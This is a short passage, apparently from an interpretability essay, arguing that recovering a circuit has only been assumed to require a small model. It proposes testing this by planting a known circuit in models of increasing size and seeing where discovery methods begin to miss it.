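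Small models are clearly easier to work with, but researchers have only assumed that recovering a circuit requires one. The most complete recovered circuits come from small networks, which also tend to have simpler tasks, fewer competing behaviours and, in some cases, weights that researchers chose or constrained. To separate the effect of size from these other conditions, researchers would need to put the same known circuit into models of increasing size and see at what size discovery methods begin to miss it.
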